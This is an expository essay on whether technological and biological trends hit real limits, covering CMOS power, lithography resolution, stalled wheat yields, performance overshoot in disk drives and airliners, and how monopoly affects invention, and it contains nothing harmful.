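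In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues look for the two voltages that give the most speed for the least energy. They find that a well-designed chip should lose about 30% as much power to leakage as it uses for switching. In their model of a simple circuit, a small gain in speed takes about 60 times as much energy with a supply of 1 volt as with 0.55 volts.

The law of nature here is the relation between leakage and temperature. It meant that each further gain in clock speed would increase heat roughly in proportion, or by more. The law still allowed faster clocks, and Danowitz and colleagues find that transistors kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) says that power had reached a level that made further increases economically questionable. At the old pace, a customer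 willing to pay for and cool twice the power would have gained at most 18 more months of progress. Manufacturers instead put several slower processors on each chip.

### Lithography, the limit that kept moving

In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and a lens focuses the image onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. Since smaller circuits run faster and cooler, progress means printing smaller features. Light blurs at small scales, and the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a lens can print:

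$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k*₁ depends on the resist, the mask and process control. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) reconstructed how experts used this formula in the late 1970s. They believed wavelengths much below 240 nanometres would be impractical, apertures could not exceed about 0.167 and *k*₁ was about 1.0. This gave a limit of 1.0 × 240/0.167 ≈ 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 micrometres. They expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to take over before the end of the 1980s.

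The aperture changed first. The leading machines of the 1970s used mirrors, which were very hard to build with apertures above 0.167. From 1978 manufacturers sold machines with glass lenses, which had no such restriction. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon soon made a series of improvements to lens-making, which experts had thought of as a mature science.

Experts had another reason to rule out larger lenses. A wafer is never perfectly flat, so the image must stay sharp over a certain distance, the depth of focus. It equals 0.5 × wavelength/aperture², so it shrinks quickly as the aperture grows. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Setting the two formulas against each other gives

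$$\frac{0.5\,\lambda}{NA^2} = 3 \times \frac{1.0\,\lambda}{NA} \quad\Rightarrow\quad NA = \frac{0.5}{3} = 0.167$$

The wavelength *λ* cancels out, so the apparent optical limit came largely from the assumed ratio of 3, which reflected how precisely chipmakers of the time could position a wafer. They learned to work with a ratio of about 1, which permits an aperture of 0.5 and a smallest feature of 480 nanometres at the same wavelength. Better resists and process control also lowered *k*₁, to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

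Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and argues that they no longer noticed they were making these assumptions. After years of small improvements to one design, engineers mistook its current performance for an absolute limit. This belief led companies to invest in X-ray lithography, and IBM alone put in over a billion dollars. The first X-ray machines were meant to produce features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they would have had to reach 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. Henderson adds that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians would have concluded that the Rayleigh criterion had predicted it.

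By 1994 the experts had a new limit of about 200 nanometres, which they expected the industry to reach within three or four years, but this limit was wrong too. Manufacturers went on to use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. With *k*₁ at 0.25, the lowest value that diffraction allows for evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure, the formula gives 36 nanometres. This limit was real for that wavelength. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, says that little room remained for improving the older machines, so it moved to a much shorter wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, known as extreme ultraviolet.

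ASML's *EUV lithography systems* and *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* give the wavelength, aperture and resolution of its current machines. The *k*₁ values in the last two rows follow from those figures.

| | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | *k*₁ | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit predicted in the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Same light, with a depth-of-focus ratio of 1 | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
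| Standard extreme-ultraviolet machine | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
| High-aperture extreme-ultraviolet machine | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 |

Features are now 180 times smaller than the predicted limit. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of 18, and the larger aperture and lower *k*₁ each account for a factor of a little over 3. In December 2025, Intel finished testing the latest high-aperture machine and planned to start early production with it in 2027 (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*).

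Experts in the 1970s correctly predicted that chipmakers would eventually need much shorter wavelengths, but they expected the change decades too early. An economic argument would have given them a better forecast. *Limits of Lithography* (2001) explains that optical machines survived largely because improving them always cost less than replacing them.

### Which assumptions are laws?

These cases suggest a way to test any stated limit, which is to write it as a formula and ask what would have to change for each number in it to move. Numbers fixed by a law of physics can stay, but any that depend on a supplier's skill, a customer's requirement or a price should be replaced with the best value that physics allows before the headroom is calculated again. In 1977 this would have meant an aperture of 1, the most a lens can have in air, and a *k*₁ of 0.25. Even at a wavelength of 240 nanometres,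 the limit would have dropped from 1,440 nanometres to 60.

An assumption about present practice can still hold for a long time. Boiler steel held back American power plants for decades, and processors still run at roughly the voltages of 2004. Lithographers could improve any of three separate quantities, and customers would pay heavily for progress on each. Processor designers relied mainly on lowering voltage to make chips cooler, but a constant of nature and room temperature blocked further reductions. It therefore helps to count the ways around a limit and ask who would pay for each.

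Today's lithography machines have less room to improve than those of 1977 had. Extreme-ultraviolet light travels through a vacuum, where the aperture can't exceed 1, and *k*₁ can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, so the smallest possible feature at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is about 3.4 nanometres. From today's 8 nanometres, that leaves a headroom of 2.4. Slides by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, engineers at ASML and the lens-maker Zeiss, show a hundredfold reduction in feature size over 35 years, or about 13% a year. At that rate the headroom would last six or seven years. Chipmakers could go further by exposing each layer several times or changing the wavelength again, but both are expensive. The latest machines cost about $380 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, compared with a few thousand dollars in the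 late 1960s.

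## Have cereal yields reached a biological ceiling?

Between 1961 and the mid-1990s, farmers in north-western Europe raised their average wheat yield by about 120 kilograms per hectare a year. Since then the average has stayed near 7.4 tonnes per hectare, and there are good data behind two competing explanations. Many agronomists concluded that the crop was close to its biological ceiling, which would mean that only better varieties could end the plateau. *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments* (Silva, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) attributes the plateau to the way farmers grow the crop, so they could raise yields with the varieties they already have.

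### From sunlight to grain

Yield potential is what a crop variety yields when it has all the water and nutrients it can use and loses nothing to pests, diseases or weeds. It is the product of four quantities:

$$Y_p = Q \times \varepsilon_i \times \varepsilon_c \times \varepsilon_p$$

*Q* is the solar energy that reaches the field during the growing season, *ε*ᵢ the share the leaves intercept, *ε*꜀ the share of intercepted energy the plant stores as biomass, and *ε*ₚ the share of biomass that becomes grain.

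Suppose 1,000 megajoules of sunlight fall on a patch of wheat. The leaves intercept about 850 megajoules. The plant stores 2.4% of that, or about 20 megajoules, and about 60% of the stored energy ends up in the grain, or about 12 megajoules.

The Green Revolution, which spread short-stemmed varieties, fertilizer and irrigation from the 1960s on, raised yield potential mainly by increasing the share of the plant's biomass that goes into grain. *Recent advances in understanding photosynthesis* puts that share at about 0.6 in modern varieties and the share of sunlight they intercept at 0.8–0.9, and describes both as close to their limits. The remaining room for improvement is in photosynthesis. According to *Photosynthesis-informed breeding to enhance Soybean (Glycine max) yield potential*, plants with wheat's type of photosynthesis could in theory store 4.6–5.1% of the energy they intercept,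 about twice what they store now. Maize uses a more efficient type and stores 3.7%, out of a possible 6%.

Rothamsted Research's *Global wheat production can be doubled shows study* also arrives at a factor of two, by comparing today's wheat varieties with an ideal variety for each region. Nobody has bred these ideal varieties, but the estimates suggest that if wheat has reached a ceiling, it is a limit of present varieties, closer to a machine's design limit than to a law of nature.

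### Why farms stop short of potential

The yield gap is the difference between yield potential and what farmers harvest. For 141 harvests in Flevoland, a very productive part of the Netherlands, Silva and colleagues simulated an average potential of 11.4 tonnes per hectare. The farmers reported 8.5 tonnes, or 75% of that potential. Of the missing 2.9 tonnes, water shortage accounted for 0.1 and nitrogen shortage for 0.5. The remaining 2.3 tonnes had other causes, which may include disease, late sowing and compacted soil.

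Small losses of this kind multiply. If late sowing, compacted soil, weeds, disease and poorly timed fertilizer each reduce the crop by 5%, the harvest is 0.95⁵, or 77% of potential. To reach 90%, the farmer would have to cut each loss to about 2%, which may not be profitable. At an assumed price of €200 a tonne, one percentage point of Flevoland's potential is worth about €23 per hectare, so an extra round of spraying that costs €40 per hectare and recovers one point loses money. For these reasons agronomists expect average farm yields to level off at roughly 70–80% of potential.

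This explains why farms fall short of potential yields, but it doesn't fully explain a plateau. Yields can rise quickly while farmers are catching up with potential, and growth should slow once they have caught up. But if farmers then keep achieving 75% of potential while breeders raise it by 1% a year, farm yields should also rise by 1% a year. Yields will stay flat only if potential stops rising or farms achieve a shrinking share of it.

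### How many cereals have stalled?

In *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013) examined 36 series of rice, wheat and maize yields from countries and regions around the world between 1965 and 2010. They fitted six models to each series: a straight line, an exponential, a line that changes slope, a line that rises to a plateau, a line that starts flat and then rises, and a curve that flattens into a plateau. They chose the model with the smallest errors, provided that its estimates were statistically significant and its errors showed no pattern over time.

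A plateau fitted the data best in 14 cases, though a straight line did about as well for Japanese rice. In two more cases, rice in Indonesia and maize in China, annual gains fell abruptly by more than 60%. These 16 cases make up 44% of all cases and 31% of the world's rice, wheat and maize production, with plateaus accounting for 21 percentage points of that production and slowdowns for 10.

Where yields were still rising, they rose by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. Indian rice yields grew by a steady 45 kilograms per hectare a year, which was 2.9% of the yield in 1970 but only 1.3% in 2010. Many forecasters had assumed constant percentage growth. One published projection had California's rice yields reaching about 15 tonnes per hectare by 2050, although they had stayed at around 9 since 1990.

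Grassini and colleagues found that it takes between 4 and 18 flat years to detect a plateau, depending on how much yields vary with the weather. The result also depends on the year the data begin. Using data from 1965 on, they dated the Dutch wheat plateau from 1993, while another team whose data began in 1979 found a steady rise. In Germany, *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* found a plateau in farm wheat yields from 1999, but it was no longer statistically significant once the 2013 and 2014 harvests were included. Using a longer series, Silva and colleagues again found German yields flat since 2000.

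At least one of the 14 plateaus, French maize, was probably a false alarm. Grassini and colleagues had only seven years of data after the apparent break. *Yield trends, variability and stagnation analysis of major crops in France*, which follows yields to 2016, finds that many French cereals stagnated after 1990 but that maize did not. The method can also miss a slowdown. American maize yields appeared to rise in a straight line to 2011, but Choices' *A slowdown in US crop yield growth* estimates that recent trend growth in American maize and wheat is less than half the rate the Department of Agriculture forecasts.

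Fitting a plateau to yield data doesn't establish why yields stopped rising. Grassini and colleagues hypothesized that wheat in north-western Europe and rice in East Asia were approaching a biophysical ceiling, but they didn't measure the ceiling. Their 14 plateaus also include maize in East Africa, where a biological ceiling is a very unlikely cause because yields are low and farmers lack fertilizer, capital and access to markets.

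### A warning sign tested on data

If farm yields stall as they approach a ceiling, a shrinking gap between actual yields and that ceiling should give advance warning. Gerber, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends reveal regions at risk*, using ten crops that supply 83% of the world's calories. Their data cover about 20,000 administrative districts from around 1975 to 2010.

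They did not use yield potential as the ceiling. For each year they estimated an "attainable yield", the level that only the best 5% of the harvested area exceeds under a given climate, soil and degree of irrigation. It typically lies 15–25% below yield potential. They then sorted the world's cropland into three categories:

- In "steady growth", attainable and actual yields both rise, and the gap between them widens.
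- In "stalled floor", attainable yields rise but actual yields stagnate.
- In "ceiling pressure", the gap is closing, attainable yields have stagnated, or both.

| Crop | Steady growth (% of area) | Stalled floor (% of area) | Ceiling pressure (% of area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 12.0 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Wheat | 28.8 | 15.5 | 55.7 |
| Sugar cane | 28.8 | 18.0 | 53.2 |
| Barley | 40.6 | 6.4 | 53.0 |
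| Oil palm | 39.7 | 10.7 | 49.6 |
| Rapeseed | 42.2 | 11.0 | 46.8 |
| Soybean | 48.0 | 11.2 | 40.8 |
| Sorghum | 51.2 | 9.1 | 39.6 |
| Maize | 60.3 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Cassava | 65.2 | 18.7 | 16.1 |

Gerber and colleagues tested whether a closing yield gap predicts a stall by measuring the trend in each district's gap from 1986 to 2000 and checking whether its yields stagnated between 2000 and 2012. For every crop studied except oil palm, stagnation was more likely where the gap had been closing, by a factor ranging from 1.78 for sugar cane to 3.75 for soybean. Because yields that have just risen fast might slow down anyway, the researchers repeated the test on only the districts with fast-growing yields and got similar results. A closing gap also predicted stagnation more reliably than the district's own past yields did. Even an estimated ceiling can therefore improve on forecasts that only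 extrapolate past trends.

A factor of three can still leave many false alarms. If 15% of districts without a warning stagnated and 45% of those with one did, 55% of the warnings would be wrong. The definition of stagnation is also loose. A district counted as stagnant if its yields had clearly risen before 2000 and the trend over the next 13 years was not clearly above zero. In places with variable weather, some districts would meet this definition by chance.

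Agronomists also disagree about how high the ceiling is. Couedel, Lollato and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical approaches are inadequate for accurate estimation of yield potential and gaps*, compared detailed crop simulations for the United States with four methods that infer potential from the best farm yields. One of the four methods gave an estimate of production potential almost double that of another. In *Moving beyond colorful maps*, the same team points out that the best yields on record may reflect unusually good weather. Gerber and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over five years, and argue that the estimated trend in attainable yield can be right even where the estimated level is too low.

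But a ceiling based on the best farms can stop rising for reasons unrelated to biology. If growing wheat is no longer worth much effort, even the best farmers may stop improving their yields, and the district will show ceiling pressure. Attainable wheat yields were clearly rising on 78% of the world's wheat area in 1975–1985 and on only 4% in 2000–2010. Determining whether biology or farmers' effort caused this slowdown requires yield data from somewhere other than farms.

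### Varieties, climate or farming?

Silva and colleagues used official Dutch variety trials, where staff give the plants ample nutrients and protect them from disease. They divided the change in farm yields between 1994 and 2016 into three parts:

1. For genetics, they compared varieties in the trials after removing the effects of good and bad years, and then measured how much better each year's new varieties were.
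2. For climate, they simulated a single variety under the same management every year, changing only the weather and the carbon dioxide in the air.
3. For management, they subtracted the first two trends from the trend in actual farm yields and attributed whatever was left to farming.

| Annual change, 1994–2016 (kg per hectare) | Northeast | Central | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | +74 | +84 | +81 |
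| Climate | +45 | +60 | +26 |
| Management (the remainder) | −67 | −99 | −114 |
| Actual farm yields | +52 | +45 | −7 |

In the southwest, better varieties and a more favourable climate should have added 107 kilograms a year, yet farm yields didn't rise. The numbers for management are negative because farms captured less and less of a growing potential, not because farmers became less competent. Farmers in these regions grow wheat, a low-value crop, in rotation with more profitable ones such as root and tuber crops. Growing those crops can compact the soil, delay wheat sowing and spread soil-borne disease. Environmental rules also limit what farmers may apply, although nitrogen use was high enough that Silva and colleagues doubt a shortage of it held yields back. "Management" here therefore includes prices and regulation, so better advice to farmers might not end the plateau.

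The Dutch evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Farm yields clearly plateaued only in the southwest and kept rising in the other two regions. The estimate for management is also wrong by however much the other two estimates are wrong combined. The climate estimate is especially open to dispute. In the simulation, climate change raises yields because extra carbon dioxide helps the wheat grow and warmth makes it flower earlier, so the grain fills around the longest days of the year. But the simulation can't reproduce damage from extreme weather, and earlier statistical studies found that climate change had reduced European yields. If climate helped less than the simulation implies, management held yields back less than the paper estimates.

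A rough check suggests that potential yields have risen more slowly than the table indicates. Flevoland lies in the central region, where genetics and climate together add 144 kilograms a year. Subtracting 22 years of those gains from a potential of 11.4 tonnes gives 8.2 tonnes in 1994. Counting farm yields back in the same way gives 7.5 tonnes. Dutch farmers would then have achieved 91% of potential, far above the level where farm yields usually stop rising. The check is rough because it combines a sample of fields with regional trends.

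### Breeding to stand still

An American-led team has found a likely source of such an error, as Moser (2026) reports in *Study: Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated* for the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. Researchers usually measure breeding progress by growing old and new varieties side by side. But an old variety's yield can fall over time as fungi and insects evolve to overcome its defences and the climate it was bred for changes. Suppose a variety yielded 8 tonnes when it was new and yields 7 today, while a modern one yields 9. The comparison shows a gain of 2 tonnes, but yield potential has risen by only 1, and the other tonne reflects maintenance breeding, which keeps yields from falling.

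The team, including Grassini and Cassman, analysed 849 wheat varieties at 17 locations in Argentina, France, Britain and the United States. Yields improved by about 73 kilograms per hectare a year, close to the Dutch figures for gains from genetics. Only about half of that improvement came from higher yield potential, and the rest was maintenance.

If the same were true in the Netherlands, halving the genetic gains would shrink the unrealized gain that Silva and colleagues attribute to management from 67–114 kilograms a year to about 30–74. The share of potential that Flevoland's farmers achieved in 1994 would drop from 91% to a more believable 82%. Half is probably too large a correction, because the Dutch trials protected their plants from disease. Even then, potential in the southwest would have risen by about 67 kilograms a year while farm yields did not rise. So the evidence still counts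 against a biological ceiling for Dutch wheat, though management explains less than Silva and colleagues estimate.

Wheat may have reached a biological ceiling in some places. *Physiological Basis of Genotypic Response to Management in Dryland Wheat* compared varieties released in the southern Great Plains of the United States between 2007 and 2016 and found no gain in yield under any tested conditions. Grassini and colleagues had already found a plateau in farm yields there. A limit in the plants themselves would produce both results, though a decade is a short time in breeding. Science Societies' *Growing more bountiful wheat* describes six decades of breeding gains farther north that have slowed recently but not stopped. Silva and colleagues also cite a first report of a possible genetic ceiling in German wheat. They also warn that new varieties may not benefit from future climate change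 as wheat has so far, because the growing season will shorten further and extreme weather will become more frequent.

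## What happens when buyers stop valuing further improvement?

Performance overshoot is improvement beyond what most buyers can use or will pay for. It can end a trend long before the technology reaches its physical limits, but often the trend continues anyway. Manufacturers face this problem when a better product costs more to make and buyers won't pay the difference. Similarly, Dutch farmers could probably harvest more wheat than they do, but the extra grain may not be worth the extra work.

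Overshoot occurs when buyers have enough performance that they would accept more for free but won't pay extra for it. It is easy to confuse with a saturated market, such as the one for mobile phones, where owners may still pay for a better model. Buyers may also start to care more about something else, such as size or convenience, and progress then moves to a measure that nobody had been charting.

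### Enough megabytes

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, based the best-known theory of overshoot on the history of hard disk drives. He argued that engineers usually improve a product faster than most customers' needs grow. Manufacturers listen to their most demanding customers, who bring the highest profits, so they keep improving the product after it meets ordinary customers' needs. This creates an opening for a "disruptive" product that performs worse on the usual measure but is smaller, simpler or cheaper.

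By 1988 the average 5.25-inch drive held nearly four times as much data as the desktop computer market required. The average 3.5-inch drive held less, but it had just reached the required level. Computer makers switched to the smaller drives, which went from under 1% of desktop sales in 1985 to 60% in 1989. These drives cost about 20% more per megabyte, but they let manufacturers build smaller computers.

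Christensen also estimated how much buyers paid for each feature of a drive. In 1986 they paid $4.72 more for a drive that was one cubic inch smaller. By 1989, when manufacturers had redesigned their computers around the smaller drives, they paid six cents more for the same reduction. Buyers next paid extra for reliability until they had enough of that too, then chose mainly on price.

Insulin followed a similar course. Manufacturers, led by Eli Lilly, cut the impurities in animal insulin from 50,000 parts per million in 1925 to 10 in 1980. Lilly then spent nearly $1 billion on a completely pure insulin made by genetically altered bacteria, and priced it 25% higher. Sales grew slowly because few patients had trouble with animal insulin. Novo, a much smaller Danish company, put its insulin in a pen that cut the time for an injection from a minute or two to under ten seconds, and easily charged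 30% more.

Disk capacity kept growing, however, and demand for it grew faster in the 1990s as programs got larger. Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet took up 1.2 megabytes in 1987 and 32 megabytes in 1995. Christensen's theory explains why leading companies lose their markets, which can happen while the technology keeps improving.

### Why firms may keep improving anyway

Adner and Levinthal, in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (2001), simulate a market where every buyer needs some minimum level of performance. Below it the product is useless to that buyer at any price. Above it the buyer will pay more for a better product, but each improvement adds less than the one before:

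$$P = P_0\,(F - F_0 + 1)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *F* is the product's performance, *F*₀ is the minimum performance the buyer will accept, *P* is the most the buyer would pay for the product, and *P*₀ is the most the buyer would pay for one that just meets the minimum. The constant *α* reflects how much buyers care about performance relative to price. Adner and Levinthal set it at 0.2, which makes the exponent 0.25. The first unit of performance above the minimum then adds 19% of *P*₀ to what the buyer will pay, and the eleventh adds only 4%.

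Two firms compete for 100 such buyers. In each period a firm can improve its product, which adds one unit of performance and 0.2 to the production cost. It can also improve its manufacturing, which cuts the cost by 5%, or divide its effort between the two. It chooses the option it expects to bring the most profit in the next period. If the product starts crude, the firms first raise its performance, and the price rises. In a typical run, they turn to cutting costs in period 12, so that more buyers can afford the product. From period 33 on, the price stays fairly level while performance keeps rising.

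Once most buyers have more performance than they need, they would pay hardly anything for further improvement. But they still choose the better of two products at the same price, so a firm that stops improving loses customers to its rival. Firms can afford to keep improving because manufacturing savings cover the added cost. At a unit cost of 4, for example, a 5% saving is worth 0.2, exactly the cost of another unit of performance. Competition can therefore keep performance rising at a stable price, so exceeding buyers' needs doesn't necessarily cause a stall. When Adner and Levinthal remove the rival from their model, the remaining firm eventually stops innovating.

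The result assumes that engineers can always achieve another improvement of the same size at the same cost, and that people keep buying. If a fixed group of buyers each bought only once, firms would have no reason to improve the product after the last sale. So in this model a full market ends progress only if nobody replaces what they own.

Adner and Levinthal support the model with price histories. Personal computers became more than four times as powerful between 1992 and 1996, but their average price stayed at around $2,000. The price of video recorders was also fairly stable from 1990 to 1997, although manufacturers added features every year. Computer prices may instead have held steady because buyers were never satisfied, since new software such as Windows 95 needed faster machines. Adner and Levinthal acknowledge this and call computers the standard example of rising minimum requirements,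 which their model leaves out. But in 1997 computers costing less than $1,000 suddenly appeared and attracted many new buyers who wanted to use the internet and could manage with less power, so at least some people had not been willing to pay for the performance previously on offer.

### How common is overshoot?

Christensen and Michael Raynor wrote that improvement outruns customers' needs in almost every industry. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked this against 77 examples from Christensen's books. They asked roughly 80 experts, most of whom were academics or had written industry histories, whether each case had four features that the theory of disruption requires.

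| Feature | Cases (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 |
| Products improved faster than most customers could absorb | 17 |
| Established firms were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 |
| Established firms floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

In 60 cases, products had not overshot what customers wanted. For example, computer animation replaced hand drawing because hand drawing was expensive, and customers had never had more quality than they wanted. An expert on surgery wondered what overshoot would mean in that field, and suggested "too little risk of death".

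Other experts objected that needs grow along with performance. As local computer networks became faster, customers found ways to use the extra bandwidth. Many people now feel they need to carry a device that would once have counted as a supercomputer. Someone who finds that a technology meets today's needs can therefore predict a stall too early, as an observer of disk drives might have in 1988.

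King (2017) points out in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that the sample should have favoured the theory, since Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases to illustrate it. The scoring also favoured it, because King and Baatartogtokh counted a feature as present if experts on the same case disagreed. But many cases had only one expert, and the question about overshoot was a poor test of what buyers would pay for. For example, patients will always prefer a safer operation, but their insurers may refuse to pay for it.

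The journal later published several replies in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Among them, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. Martin Bienenstock also disputed the conclusions, and Ezra Zuckerman asked whether supporters and critics had both been emphasizing the wrong parts of the theory.

The economist Joshua Gans had already called overshoot a "side-show" in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. He argued that a company can give its customers exactly what they want and still lose to a newcomer, and that it is hard to tell when customers have too much of anything. Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot is essential to the theory because it gives newcomers their opening. Gans would also drop the 24 cases in which established firms weren't improving, because he thinks the theory was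 never meant for them. Even if all 17 cases of overshoot were among the other 53, they would make up only about a third of that group.

Overshoot seems to be much less common than Christensen believed. The survey can't show how often overshoot causes stalls, because Christensen and Raynor collected stories of companies in trouble, whether or not the technology stopped improving.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

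Buyers were a major reason that airliners stopped getting faster. Propeller airliners of the early 1950s cruised at around 500 kilometres per hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900, and so do the large airliners on sale today.

Drag rises steeply as a jet approaches the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 kilometres per hour at cruising altitude. Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so some of it passes the speed of sound when the aircraft is only at about 80% of that speed, and shock waves form on the wing. Engineers have delayed the rise in drag to about 85% by sweeping wings back and reshaping them. Below that point, a jet can fly faster without using much more fuel per kilometre. The first jets achieved most of the speed available before drag rises, and going beyond it would take much more fuel per kilometre.

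Concorde showed how expensive. It carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. The fuel an aircraft burns per seat for each kilometre depends on three things:

$$\text{fuel per seat-km} \propto \frac{\text{weight per seat}}{\text{lift-to-drag ratio} \times \text{engine efficiency}}$$

Wings must produce enough lift to carry the aircraft's weight, and the lift-to-drag ratio is the lift they produce per unit of drag. Engine efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that goes into pushing the aircraft forward. The table compares Concorde with an early Boeing 747 in round figures.

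| | Boeing 747 | Concorde | Effect on Concorde's fuel per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight per seat (tonnes) | 0.94 | 1.85 | × 2.0 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 17 | 7 | × 2.4 |
| Engine efficiency | 33% | 40% | × 0.8 |
| Combined | | | × 4 (approx.) |

Between London and New York, Concorde burned roughly 0.8 tonnes of fuel per seat and the 747 about 0.2. Concorde made the trip in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. The extra 0.6 tonnes is about 200 US gallons. Before the 1973 oil crisis, when jet fuel cost around 12 cents a gallon, that came to $24, or $7 for each hour saved, which was less than twice the average American hourly wage. By 1980 fuel cost nearly 90 cents a gallon, and each hour saved took about $51 of extra fuel, more than seven times the average wage. The full cost was higher, because these figures are for full flights and exclude maintenance and the aircraft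 itself.

Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, months before the oil crisis, so expensive fuel can't be the only reason it failed. They could already buy the 747, which carried about four times as many people on a similar amount of fuel. Bans on supersonic flight over land also limited Concorde's routes. Only British Airways and Air France flew their own Concordes in regular service, with seven each. British Airways eventually made an operating profit by charging more than first-class fares, but the British and French governments had paid for the development. Enough passengers would pay those fares to save time that the airlines could fill a few flights a day, but there were too few to pay for a successor.

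Each further increase in speed of the same size also saves less time. On a flight of 5,500 kilometres, going from 500 to 900 kilometres per hour saves almost five hours, and adding another 400 kilometres per hour saves less than two. Faster flight also doesn't shorten the trip to the airport.

Boeing tried again to develop a faster airliner in 2001 with the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound and shortened journeys by 15–20%. Airlines preferred lower running costs, so at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped the plan and turned to what became the 787, which flies at ordinary speeds and burns about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it replaced. Boeing has delivered more than a thousand 787s.

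The airspeed record rose from about 2,260 kilometres per hour in 1958 to 3,530 in 1976, where it plateaued. Both record-holders were American military aircraft, whose buyer wanted speed for reasons unrelated to ticket sales. A chart of the record would have shown strong progress over those 18 years, even though most airline passengers flew no faster than before.

Extra performance costs more in airliners than in computers. A new processor cost little more to make than the slower one it replaced, so manufacturers could include speed that buyers wouldn't have paid extra for. An airline pays for speed in fuel on every flight. Competition then discourages speed, because a rival with slower aircraft can sell cheaper tickets.

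### What forecasters could have seen

The most direct warning sign is a shrinking price premium for improvements. The premium for a smaller disk drive fell by 99% in three years, and Lilly struggled to charge more for purer insulin. But a shrinking premium shows only that buyers have enough. To predict a stall, a forecaster also has to know whether the next improvement will make the product more expensive to build or run. Improvements mostly didn't raise these costs for computers in the 1990s, but they did for airliners after 1958.

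Poor sales of the most advanced product are another sign. The Convair 990, which entered service in 1962, was the fastest airliner of its day. Convair built only 37, while Boeing sold more than 700 of its 707s for commercial use. So several years before Concorde first flew, airlines had shown little interest in a small gain in speed. The evidence wasn't conclusive, since the 990 arrived late and fell short of its promised performance. Low sales also don't always mean low demand. Sales of the 3.5-inch drive were low in 1985, but it took most of the desktop market within four years.

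Forecasters can also ask buyers which features matter most to them, as Boeing did with the Sonic Cruiser, but the answer depends on which buyers they ask. Lilly's marketers listened most closely to diabetes specialists, who saw the most difficult cases, including the fraction of a percent of patients who had become resistant to animal insulin. Those doctors still saw purer insulin as an important improvement, although most patients were happy with the insulin they already had.

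## Does a lack of competition stop progress?

When Adner and Levinthal removed one of the two firms from their simulated market, the other eventually stopped innovating. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether real monopolies do the same. A monopolist has less pressure to improve, but it also has more money for research and can keep more of what an invention earns. Since theory supports both sides, the most useful evidence comes from industries where competition arrived suddenly. Progress resumed in some of them, even though the physics and most of the equipment were the same as before.

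### What an invention is worth to a monopolist

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what the same cost-cutting invention earns in a competitive industry and in a monopoly. Suppose demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units sold, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 50 to 40.

In the competitive industry, rivalry keeps the price at 50, so producers sell 50 units. An outside inventor can charge them a royalty of up to 10 per unit, since at any higher royalty they would go back to the old method. The inventor earns 10 × 50 = 500.

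A monopolist sets whatever price brings the most profit:

| | Unit cost | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 50 | 75 | 25 | 625 |
| After the invention | 40 | 70 | 30 | 900 |

The monopolist gains only 275, because most of the new profit replaces profit it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect. If the invention cost 400 to develop, the outside inventor would go ahead and the monopolist would not.

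The difference is proportionally greatest for small improvements. With this demand curve, a tiny cost reduction is worth twice as much in the competitive industry because that industry makes twice as many units. Cutting the cost to zero would be worth 2,500 to the outside inventor, only a third more than the 1,875 it would be worth to the monopolist. Monopoly should therefore do more harm to steady, incremental progress than to rare breakthroughs.

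Arrow assumes that no other firm can enter the market. If a rival could obtain the invention, it could charge just under 50 and take every sale, leaving the monopolist with nothing. To prevent this, the monopolist would pay up to 900 for the invention, while the rival would pay only about 500. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. It suggests that a monopolist loses interest in improvement when its position is secure, but that a large firm with a credible challenger may invest heavily.

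### Schumpeter and the inverted U

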